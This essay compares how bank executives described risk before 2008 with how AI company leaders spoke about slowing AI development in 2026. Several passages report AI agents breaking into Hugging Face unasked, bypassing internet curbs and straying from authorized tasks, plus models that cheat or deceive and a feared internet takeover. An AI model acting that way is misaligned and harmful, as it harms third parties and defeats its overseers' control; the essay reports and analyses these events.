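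Chief executives' decisions to keep their shares are weaker evidence of belief than they first look, because an executive can't sell as freely as a trader can decline to buy a beach house. If he sells heavily just before bad news, he may face insider trading charges, and investors who see the sale will ask what he knows. An executive who was uneasy but far from certain might well have kept his shares.

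Chuck Prince testified that he held on to almost all his Citigroup stock, which he would hardly have done if he had expected the bank to need a rescue. Yet in the summer of 2007 he already thought the buyout loans were bad business and was warning his directors in private. A banker can fear a bad year without expecting his bank to collapse, so outsiders can learn little from Prince's keeping the stock about how worried he was.

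Prince's management decisions also suggest that he wanted to hear bad news. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that his first act as chief executive in 2003 was to appoint David Bushnell, a former trader, as chief risk officer and have him report directly to Prince. Risk staff had previously answered to the businesses they were checking, and Bushnell's pay did not depend on those businesses' profits. He was one of the two people who urged caution in the September 2007 meetings about super-senior slices, though that was too late to save the bank much money. A chief executive who meant to hide the bank's risks would probably not have given his risk officer this much independence.

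### The money they had already taken out

After Lehman failed, newspaper columnists used the losses of Richard Fuld, its chief executive, as proof that bankers had not gambled knowingly. His shares lost $931 million between Lehman's peak share price in February 2007 and its bankruptcy. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, had shares worth $963 million at their peak and sold them for $61 million.

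Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, thought this omitted most of what mattered. They added up what the five highest-ranking executives at each firm had received from bonuses and share sales since 2000. The amounts below are in January 2009 dollars. The share counts exclude one executive at each firm whose 2008 holdings were not public.

| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
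|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net cash from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Shares sold, 2000–2007 | 8.1 million | 23.5 million |
| Shares still held in 2008 | 6.8 million | 18.8 million |

The Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion and the Lehman team about $1 billion. After subtracting what they owned at the start, they were still ahead by roughly $600 million and $400 million, respectively. Shareholders who bought in 2000 and held on lost most or all of their money. Neither firm could reclaim the bonuses it had paid for record profits that then vanished.

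An executive can lose a fortune and still gain from the risk that destroyed it. As a simplified example, suppose he receives a million shares a year for eight years, sells half of each batch at once and keeps the rest. If the firm is cautious and its shares stay at $10, he ends up with $40 million in cash and $40 million in shares. If the firm takes big risks, and its shares trade at $40 for eight years and then become worthless, he collects $160 million in cash and loses $160 million on paper. He still has twice as much as he would have had at the cautious firm. Someone who bought shares at $10 before the boom and held them loses the whole investment.

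This executive had a reason to prefer the risky firm whether or not he ever thought about it. But he did not know the crash was coming, or he would have sold everything and doubled his money. Bebchuk and colleagues likewise write that the executives' decision not to sell all their holdings indicates that they did not anticipate the collapse. In *Paid to Fail* (2010), a summary of the research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they asked whether the firms' decisions came from hubris and errors in judgment or from flawed incentives, and concluded that nobody could rule out the incentives.

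The figures on stock sales are hard to read as evidence of what the bankers believed. Fuld made his largest sales close to the top of the market, about $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006, up from $20 million in 2004. The increase does not necessarily mean he was getting out, because Lehman's rising share price made every sale larger, the firm made executives wait years before they could sell much of their stock, and he still held almost 11 million shares in 2008. Cayne's sales were largest in 2003 and had fallen to about $12 million by 2006. If he had seen the crash coming, he would not have sold less as it approached.

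### Why two studies of pay disagree

The disagreement between the two papers is narrower than Bhagat and Bolton (2011) suggest in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*. Bhagat and Bolton present them as rival accounts of the crisis, one in which pay programs led bankers to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders, and one in which pay was not to blame.

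Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their starting dates. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, when bank shares were near their peak, so nearly everybody who held bank stock shows a loss. Bebchuk and colleagues start in 2000 and include seven good years. Fuld has heavy losses by the first method, while the second counts the about $460 million he had taken from share sales and more than $60 million in bonuses.

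The two studies also examine different groups of firms. Fahlenbrach and Stulz ask whether banks with one kind of pay did better than banks with another. If nearly every bank paid its chief executive in a way that rewarded risk, that comparison would miss the effect of such pay. Bebchuk and colleagues study two firms that had already collapsed, so they can show that executives there profited from the boom but not that different pay would have saved either firm.

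Even the odd result about larger stakes can fit both accounts. Fahlenbrach and Stulz call a chief executive's incentives good when he gains and loses along with his shareholders. But when a bank has borrowed nearly all its money, shareholders keep the profits if a risk pays off, while lenders and taxpayers bear part of the loss if it fails. A chief executive who shares those shareholders' gains and losses is therefore not necessarily careful.

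Both groups of researchers think the bank chiefs did not expect their firms to collapse. They disagree about what made the chiefs willing to take the risk, and neither group's conclusions depend on whether the chiefs were lying.

### "Flying blind"

Among bank leaders, Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide is the hardest to describe as simply wrong. His company had grown partly by selling whatever its rivals sold. Time (2009) reported the SEC's claim that Countrywide had gradually loosened its lending standards to do this and protect its market share.

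Countrywide kept many of its pay-option loans, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month. If they paid less than the interest, the unpaid part was added to their debt. On September 26, 2006, the day after a meeting about these loans, Mozilo wrote in an email that there was no way "with any reasonable certainty" to assess the risk of holding them (SEC, *Excerpts of E-Mails From Angelo Mozilo*). He said the only record to go by came from another lender, World Savings, which had relied on borrowers owning a good share of their homes. Countrywide relied on credit scores, and Mozilo said he would always rather have that kind of security. He concluded that "we are flying blind" on how the loans would perform if unemployment rose and house prices fell.

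Mozilo's reasoning was good. A credit score shows whether someone has paid his bills in ordinary times, but when house prices fall, the borrower's stake in the home protects the lender. He had identified the weak point in his company's loans about two years before the worst of the crisis.

In April 2006, Mozilo also criticized a different Countrywide product, a type of subprime loan that was very profitable for the company. He told David Sambol, Countrywide's president, that he had never seen a "more toxic" product in all his years in the business, according to American Banker's *Mozilo, Two Others Accused in Fraud, Trading*.

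Countrywide told investors something different. The SEC quoted Mozilo as calling the company "a role model to others in terms of responsible lending", and Countrywide claimed in its annual report for 2006 that it had "prudently underwritten" its pay-option loans. In June 2009 the SEC sued Mozilo, Sambol and the finance chief, Eric Sieracki, alleging in *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki* that they had falsely assured the market that Countrywide had avoided its competitors' excesses. If the SEC was right that Countrywide's policy was to match every rival's product, the company had done nearly the opposite.

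Mozilo also sold stock. In the last quarter of 2006, within months of the "flying blind" email, he set up plans to sell nearly $140 million of shares he had acquired through options. The SEC called this insider trading. Pacific Coast Business Times reported that he denied wrongdoing and said he had arranged the sales because he expected to retire. He settled in October 2010 for $67.5 million without admitting the charges, so no jury decided what he had believed.

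It is easy to read too much into the emails. The SEC chose the excerpts to win a lawsuit, and a chief executive who tells his deputies that a product is dangerous is doing his job. When Mozilo wrote "flying blind", he meant that he did not know how the loans would perform, not that he expected them to fail. Someone that uncertain can hope for the best with a fairly clear conscience.

Investors heard that Countrywide's loans were "prudently underwritten", which implies that someone had measured the risk and found it acceptable, without learning that Mozilo did not know the risk. His July 2007 earnings call was franker than most, but Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, said that Countrywide never told its investors about the worries in the emails. The company mainly concealed its ignorance. Hiding ignorance is probably easier to live with than hiding a known loss, and it may be more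 common.

Kerry Killinger ran Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in September 2008. The Senate investigators who examined Goldman Sachs also obtained his emails. In March 2005 he told his chief risk officer that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market. He wrote that people in city after city thought their own prices could not fall, which he said was typically the sign of a bubble. His bank was expanding its high-risk lending at the time.

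Killinger's email, written well over a year before house prices peaked, is a clearer forecast than anything Mozilo wrote. It proves that he was worried and that his worry did not stop him. It also rules out the defense that nobody in his position could have imagined a national fall in house prices. To prove that he hid his worry, one would need to compare the email with reassurances he gave investors in the same months.

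### How much was error and how much concealment?

The answer depends on what a banker was reassuring people about. Nearly all the evidence suggests that, until early 2008, bank chiefs sincerely but wrongly believed their own firms would survive. They kept their shares, and even the scholars most critical of their pay think they did not see the collapse coming. Error also seems a better explanation than deceit for bankers' reassurances that top-rated mortgage securities were safe. The top managers of Citigroup and Merrill Lynch seem not to have known how many of these securities their firms held, and the specialists below them were buying second homes, which suggests they did not expect a housing crash.

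People who dealt directly with borrowers, or ran firms that did, had good reason to know that lending standards had slipped. Mozilo and Bowen knew, and Prince later said that everybody did. Bankers therefore concealed more when they said their lending was careful than when they said super-senior slices were safe. Some leaders may have hidden what they knew about the loans while sincerely believing that the securities were safe, because they expected rising house prices and thick layers of protection to cover the losses.

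People can sincerely believe something because they profit from believing it, which falls between honest error and concealment. Cheng and colleagues point out that their results would fit this too, since bad incentives can distort beliefs as well as actions. Michael Raynes of Citigroup's CDO desk and Prince both had reasons not to look harder. Raynes may have believed his own sales pitch, and Prince may have felt no need to question the bank's low public figure for subprime exposure, so neither was necessarily lying.

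Whether the bankers believed their reassurances matters for choosing a remedy. Bebchuk and colleagues want pay to depend on long-term results, so that nobody can cash in on profits that later disappear. Cheng and colleagues doubt that changing pay alone would prevent another crisis, because groupthink in a workplace can make people overoptimistic even when their own money is at stake.

Overall, the evidence indicates that the bankers gave similar reassurances mostly because they were wrong in the same way, perhaps by a wide margin. But this evidence is strongest for the people who spoke least in public. The 400 managers studied by Cheng and colleagues gave no earnings calls. The evidence about chief executives consists of their shareholdings, which reveal little about whether they were moderately worried, and a few private documents that became public through lawsuits or investigations.

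Countrywide and Washington Mutual also show why it is risky to infer chief executives' views from those of their staff. Nine of the 400 managers worked at Countrywide and 23 at Washington Mutual, too few to give separate results for either firm. On average, the managers in the sample bought more housing during the boom, while the two chief executives were writing to colleagues about toxic loans and a bubble. Middle managers may have been closest to the securities, but a chief executive could see the whole company and had spent longer in the business. At these two firms, the chief executive who reassured the public seems to have been more worried than many of his employees.

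## When have AI leaders' risk statements moved together?

AI leaders make most of their remarks about catastrophe in essays, interviews and posts on X, where anyone can see the date and often the hour, so it is fairly easy to work out who spoke first. Their private remarks come out only in pieces, such as when someone tells a reporter what a leader said to staff.

AI leaders' statements about risk have moved together most clearly in May 2023 and September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the hour of each statement made on September 12, 2026. The wording of the replies comes from The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026) and The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. Asianet Newsable (2026) and Mint reported most of the objections.

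| Date | Speaker and forum | What the speaker said | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, joint statement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | All three kept building more capable models |
| January 26, 2026 | Amodei, essay | AI will test "who we are as a species", but slowing it substantially is untenable | He called for a slowdown in September |
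| July 14, 2026 | Hassabis, published plan | A new standards body should test frontier models and could coordinate a slowdown | He pointed back to the plan on September 12 |
| September 11, 2026 | Altman, to staff, as Bloomberg reported | OpenAI was open to slowing alongside other leading companies | He backed pacing in public the next day |
| September 12, 10 a.m. | Amodei, essay | "We must slow the pace" | Anthropic let in outside evaluators |
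| September 12, 11 a.m. | Musk, X | "Dario is right" | He suggested that rivals test one another's models before release |
| September 12, 12:30 p.m. | Altman, X | "We need to pace the frontier" | He spoke of a pact in October |
| September 12, 7 p.m. | Hassabis, X | "The direction is correct" | He did not promise to let evaluators into Google DeepMind |
| September 13, 2026 | Nadella, X | He welcomed "deliberate pacing" | He said Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its own models |
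| From September 13, 2026 | Trump, remarks in Ireland and posts on Truth Social | The idea that AI could destroy the world was a "Hoax" | He signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29 |
| September 14, 2026 | Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, All-In Summit | "We're not going to let that happen" | He told Congress in December that America must win the AI competition |
| About September 14, 2026 | Hock Tan, head of the chipmaker Broadcom, CNBC | The debate had not changed his outlook for AI chips | Broadcom's shares fell 4.8 percent that Monday |
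| About September 15, 2026 | Zuckerberg, public remarks | AI companies already have commercial reasons to invest in safety | He told investors in October that Muse, Meta's AI, would be highly profitable |
| By October 12, 2026 | Altman, interview with Time | "It is a good time to slow down" | OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models |
| November 30, 2026 | Amodei, essay, and Altman, blog post hours later | Amodei called a stop "infeasible and undesirable" but urged a slower pace; Altman wanted limits on superintelligence | Anthropic put off training its next model until January |

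### From 2023 to January 2026

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did several hundred researchers and executives. They endorsed identical wording, but as part of an organized effort, and the statement did not commit them to any action. Musk did not sign, although two months earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zuckerberg signed neither document.

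Over the next two years these leaders kept saying that AI was dangerous, but they argued less for restraint. In May 2023 Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would go badly at 10 to 20 percent while his own company, xAI, raced to catch up with the others. Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits in October 2024, then said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. Their estimates of the danger had not fallen much, so less alarm cannot explain why they talked less about slowing down.

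Amodei gave one possible reason in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) noted that he also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He called "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies held back.

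### The summer of 2026

By June, Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He had not yet asked for the whole industry to slow down, which would be a bigger step.

Hassabis went further on July 14, proposing a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA, the organization that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), companies would hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether users could get around its safeguards, and whether it showed signs of deception. Participation would be voluntary at first but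 later required to sell a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies if necessary. By mid-August, other AI leaders had endorsed the proposal for a standards body (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026).

Also in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but were careful not to ask for an immediate slowdown. Their explanation, that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", closely resembles Chuck Prince's account of buyout lending.

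During a test that month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Mint reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade.

Altman's position was also changing. On September 11, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down together with other leading companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called in an essay for a coordinated slowdown.

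### Nine hours on a Saturday

The next morning Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He said this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

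The claim about speed later received some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited the researchers, but their estimate is still better evidence than its chief executive's word. The forecast about the internet remains a guess, and the period it covers does not begin until March 2027.

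Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He had doubted that the extra time would be useful, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 the models could act on their own and sometimes cheat or deceive, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

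Amodei had not dropped the objection about authoritarian countries that he raised in January. Berkowitz quotes a later passage in which Amodei says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. In January, Chinese competition had been his reason for ruling out a substantial slowdown, but by September he was using it to work out how large a slowdown could be.

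Musk replied first, with three words and no explanation. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, which fits the Bloomberg report. He also promised to admit independent evaluators on the terms Amodei had proposed. Hassabis said the details needed work and pointed to his own plan.

Infobae pointed out that the four men had each agreed to something different. Amodei wanted Anthropic to choose and hire evaluators who would work inside the company, with desks, badges and laptops, and have the right to publish what they found. Hassabis wanted an outside body under government supervision. Altman had promised to copy Amodei's arrangement. Musk had said Amodei was right but not what he was right about.

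Musk's agreement is the hardest to interpret. According to Infobae, he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as a set-up only days earlier. He also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers, as International Business Times noted in *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. But he may have been returning to an old opinion, because he had signed the 2023 letter, as Grech (2026) pointed out in *Dario Is Right*. Berkowitz overlooked that letter and was surprised by Musk's reply, thinking he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

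Nadella joined on Sunday. In a post reproduced in *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026), he supported "deliberate pacing" and "embedded evaluators". But he spent much of the post arguing that a handful of companies must not control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that Microsoft's customers should be able to build their own systems without depending on a single AI provider.

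A few days after the essay, Altman followed with a longer post describing a "narrow middle path" between losing control to AI and letting one company, country or person gain too much power through it. He also backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### Those who disagreed

Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use to train their models, so a real slowdown could cost it sales. But Huang also argued that the choice between speed and safety was "a false choice", and that market forces could keep companies in check without new laws. He said companies should run as fast as they can, and stop to get things right if a product or the company itself was out of control.

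Huang and Amodei agree that a company should stop when it loses control, but they disagree about whether it will know in time. Amodei feared that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand it, in which case a company might not recognize when to stop. Outside evaluators are supposed to help companies recognize this. Huang's approach works well for dangers that show up early and do limited damage.

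Zuckerberg thought that trust and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) were becoming what would set one company's AI apart from another's. He thought a company that neglected them would fall behind and could be liable for any harm its models caused. As an example, he said that Meta, as part of its ordinary work, had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

This argument is probably good for faults that customers notice. It is much weaker for catastrophe, because the threat of a lawsuit means little if nobody survives to sue. Bank chiefs also had strong reasons to avoid ruin, including large holdings of their own banks' shares, but these incentives didn't save the banks.

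CNBC asked Tan whether the debate had changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, and he said, "No, not in the least." He expected demand to stay strong as AI moved from training into everyday commercial use. Reports listed him among the skeptics, but his answer was about chip demand and is compatible with any view of how likely a catastrophe is.

Several other executives agreed there was a danger but objected to the remedy. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, told CNBC that "the genie's out of the bottle", because models already available could behave dangerously. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, wanted independent evaluations but no limits negotiated by the leading AI companies. Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, called pacing "a ninja move" that might be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy. Michael Burry, an investor,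 and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also suspected the companies of acting in their own interest.

Trump was the most prominent person to reject the danger itself. In Ireland on September 13, he said that some guardrails might be necessary but that critics were describing things that "won't happen", according to Asianet Newsable. He went further on Truth Social, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging the government to regulate them felt to him like "a trojan horse", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that hasty rules would make the US lose the race to China. Hindustan Times reported all three reactions in a column suggesting that the executives might be hiding a slowdown in their progress.

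Senator Bernie Sanders had the opposite objection, that pacing did not go far enough. He wanted a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and compared pacing to easing off the gas pedal while racing toward a cliff.

### October to December

Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Amodei later wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Nvidia and Meta also signed, so Huang and Zuckerberg could reject a slowdown and still accept outside checks.

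Altman told Time it was a good time to slow down model development. He also suggested that the leading companies might be close to announcing a pact to do so, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (October 12, 2026). Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, disagreed, saying developers could add safety features to existing systems without slowing down.

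Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest on record. It had repeatedly warned investors beforehand that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It also released two new frontier models in November.

Eleven days after the share sale, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still wanted AI companies to slow down through what he called the most treacherous stretch of the journey, and he asked for a law setting speed limits on AI that improves itself.

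The phrase about stopping is consistent with the September essay, which had already said that pacing "does not mean halting". Between the two essays, Amodei went from asking companies to coordinate to asking Congress for legislation, which suggests that any pact among the companies had not gone far enough for him.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Several large AI stocks had fallen by 4 to 8 percent after his September essay, but Anthropic's shares rose on the day he announced the delay.

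Altman published a blog post the same day, arguing for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, which could be relaxed as people became more capable and safety methods improved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that the post came only hours after Amodei's essay. But the day was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, which may well be why Altman chose it. The two men also proposed different limits, with Amodei wanting to limit how fast AI improves and Altman how far it gets ahead of people.

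### How close together were they?

On Saturday, September 12, the heads of four competing companies supported a slower pace within nine hours, and Nadella joined them by the next day. In the summer of 2007, Merrill Lynch, Countrywide and AIG gave their reassurances over 23 days, on dates set by the earnings calendar. The AI leaders' statements did not follow a shared schedule of this kind.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis spoke when they did because they were answering Amodei, whom they all named. They had read his essay and publicly agreed with it, which is closer to signing a petition than to five people independently reaching the same conclusion on one weekend. The essay prompted them to speak that day, but they may have held the same view for years.

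A better test is what each had said before. Hassabis had published his plan, including a possible slowdown, on July 14, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so he can't have been reacting to that news or to an essay that came out two months later. Before the essay appeared, Altman had told his staff much the same thing he told the public. Musk had supported a pause in 2023, although his remark about Coxon suggests he was not especially worried in early September. Amodei changed his position the most, since in January he had rejected the substantial slowing he demanded in September.

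He attributed the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, which everybody in the industry knew about. Several people who were already somewhat worried might each have become more worried after such a summer, without copying anybody. Those who opposed a slowdown had seen the same news and drawn different conclusions, as PIMCO and Goldman Sachs did with the mortgage data before 2008.

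The wording shows more sign of borrowing. "Pacing the frontier" came from the employees' letter, which Amodei linked to when he used the phrase. Altman then repeated it, and Nadella's "deliberate pacing" is close to the letter's phrase "deliberately pace". Amodei had proposed "employee-like access" for evaluators, and Altman used the same three words two and a half hours later. Hassabis used none of these terms, as one would expect from someone who already had his own plan. The shared phrases show where people got their terms, and people naturally use a colleague's term when they agree with him.

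Opponents of the slowdown also talked alike. Trump, Johnson and later Huang all spoke of a race that America had to win, while Burry, Sacks and Vance suspected a hidden motive. Trump phoned in to Huang's event on September 14, and Huang promised him on stage that the slowdown would not happen. If using the same words in the same week is a reason to suspect the supporters of herding, it is a reason to suspect their opponents too.

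In the clearest case of one leader following another, Altman called Amodei's proposal on evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The argument may have persuaded him, or he may have thought OpenAI would look bad if its main rival had evaluators and it did not.

Amodei wants competitors to feel that second kind of pressure. In his November essay, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite the practice whether or not they care about it, and so mislead rivals about its importance. A company that adopts a safety practice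 to keep up in hiring is herding, although the result may be good for everybody.

Any count of these leaders' risk statements also depends heavily on which sources it includes, because their warnings appeared mostly in essays, interviews and posts. In October, when companies report to their investors, Zuckerberg talked about Muse's profits and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, predicted a "golden year ahead" for productivity. Musk suggested that SpaceX, which now owns his AI business, might reach annual revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, which collected these remarks in early December, quoted Amodei's warning beside them. A researcher who read only the essays would think the industry was frightened, but might find no mention of catastrophe in the remarks to investors.

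## Which pressures on the bankers also act on AI leaders?

Competitors, staff and investors all gave Citigroup reasons to keep making loans that Chuck Prince thought were bad. He wanted regulators to make every bank stop, but the regulators got much of their information from the banks. AI leaders face some version of each of these pressures, though some are weaker.

### Can one company stop alone?

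Prince argued that if Citigroup refused a bad buyout loan, a competitor would make it. AI leaders make much the same argument about AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other companies near the frontier verifiably did so too, Lawfare reported. Altman told his staff that he hoped other companies would follow if OpenAI slowed, though some might refuse, according to Khaleej Times.

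Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, called this a prisoner's dilemma, Asianet Newsable reported. Suppose each of two companies earns $40 billion if it races while the other slows, $30 billion if both slow, $20 billion if both race and $10 billion if it slows alone. Each company earns $10 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and earn $20 billion each, although each would have earned $30 billion if both had slowed. Real companies can watch and respond to each other, so a promise to slow if the other does may work, provided each can check that the other is keeping it.

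Anthropic has changed one of its own safety rules because of competitive pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable, and for years it included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule may be more honest, if Anthropic would have broken the old one anyway. Prince also spoke of the pressure while the boom was still going, but Anthropic went further by rewriting a safety rule.

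Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back several times in 2026 without waiting for the other. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced some of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's September decisions are reported in Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). For Anthropic's Mythos model, the source is what Amodei himself wrote on X, which is summarized in a skeptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

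| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Until June |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, including its largest planned run | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run restarted on August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which models practice) and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
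| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks | It shelved the planned October release |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

These decisions show that a company can stop while its competitors carry on, which contradicts the strongest version of Prince's argument. But most of the training pauses of known length lasted weeks, and OpenAI paused after its agents had broken out of their limits or its tests had gone badly. A company can much more easily justify a pause to its staff and investors if it needs to fix something than if it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

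Two of the six also held back only a release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk suggested this as a general approach, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would do much less about what Amodei fears most, because AI that helps build its successor does that work inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

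The November delay was different, since Amodei said no particular incident had caused it. WPXI reported that he called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But smaller experiments continued, so Anthropic will probably recover some of the time.

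A long pause would be much more expensive. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic warned its investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that did not adopt them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest of "pacing" only if the whole industry did. He also thought using AI to build better AI was the core of the company's business plan.

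Anthropic's new waiting rule roughly indicates how much delay the company thinks it can bear alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

AI companies are therefore under strong pressure not to stop alone, probably stronger than Citigroup faced, since Citigroup had many other businesses. This pressure mostly rules out long pauses, so leaders who cite it to explain why they cannot slow down at all are overstating it.

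### Would the staff leave?

Prince thought his traders would have left for other banks if he had told them to sit out a boom. AI researchers can also change employers easily, and each brings in a lot of money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and $35 billion of revenue over the previous twelve months, or $6.6 million per employee.

Engineers do not seem to avoid cautious employers, judging by the best-known figures on their moves between AI companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for caution of the three, but it was also growing fast and its shares were gaining value, so many of these engineers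 may have moved for those reasons instead.

Amodei offers more direct evidence. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. But he heard this from people who had accepted his offer, and anyone who turned Anthropic down because it seemed too careful would have been less likely to tell him so.

People who leave an AI company because they think it is moving too fast tend to explain themselves in public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times, resigned in September with a warning about extinction. His resignation may have affected when some AI leaders spoke that month. Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) attributed all of their September statements to it, but this overstates its effect, because Hassabis had published his plan in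 July. A researcher who left because the company had become too slow would have little reason to publish a letter, so such departures are easy to miss.

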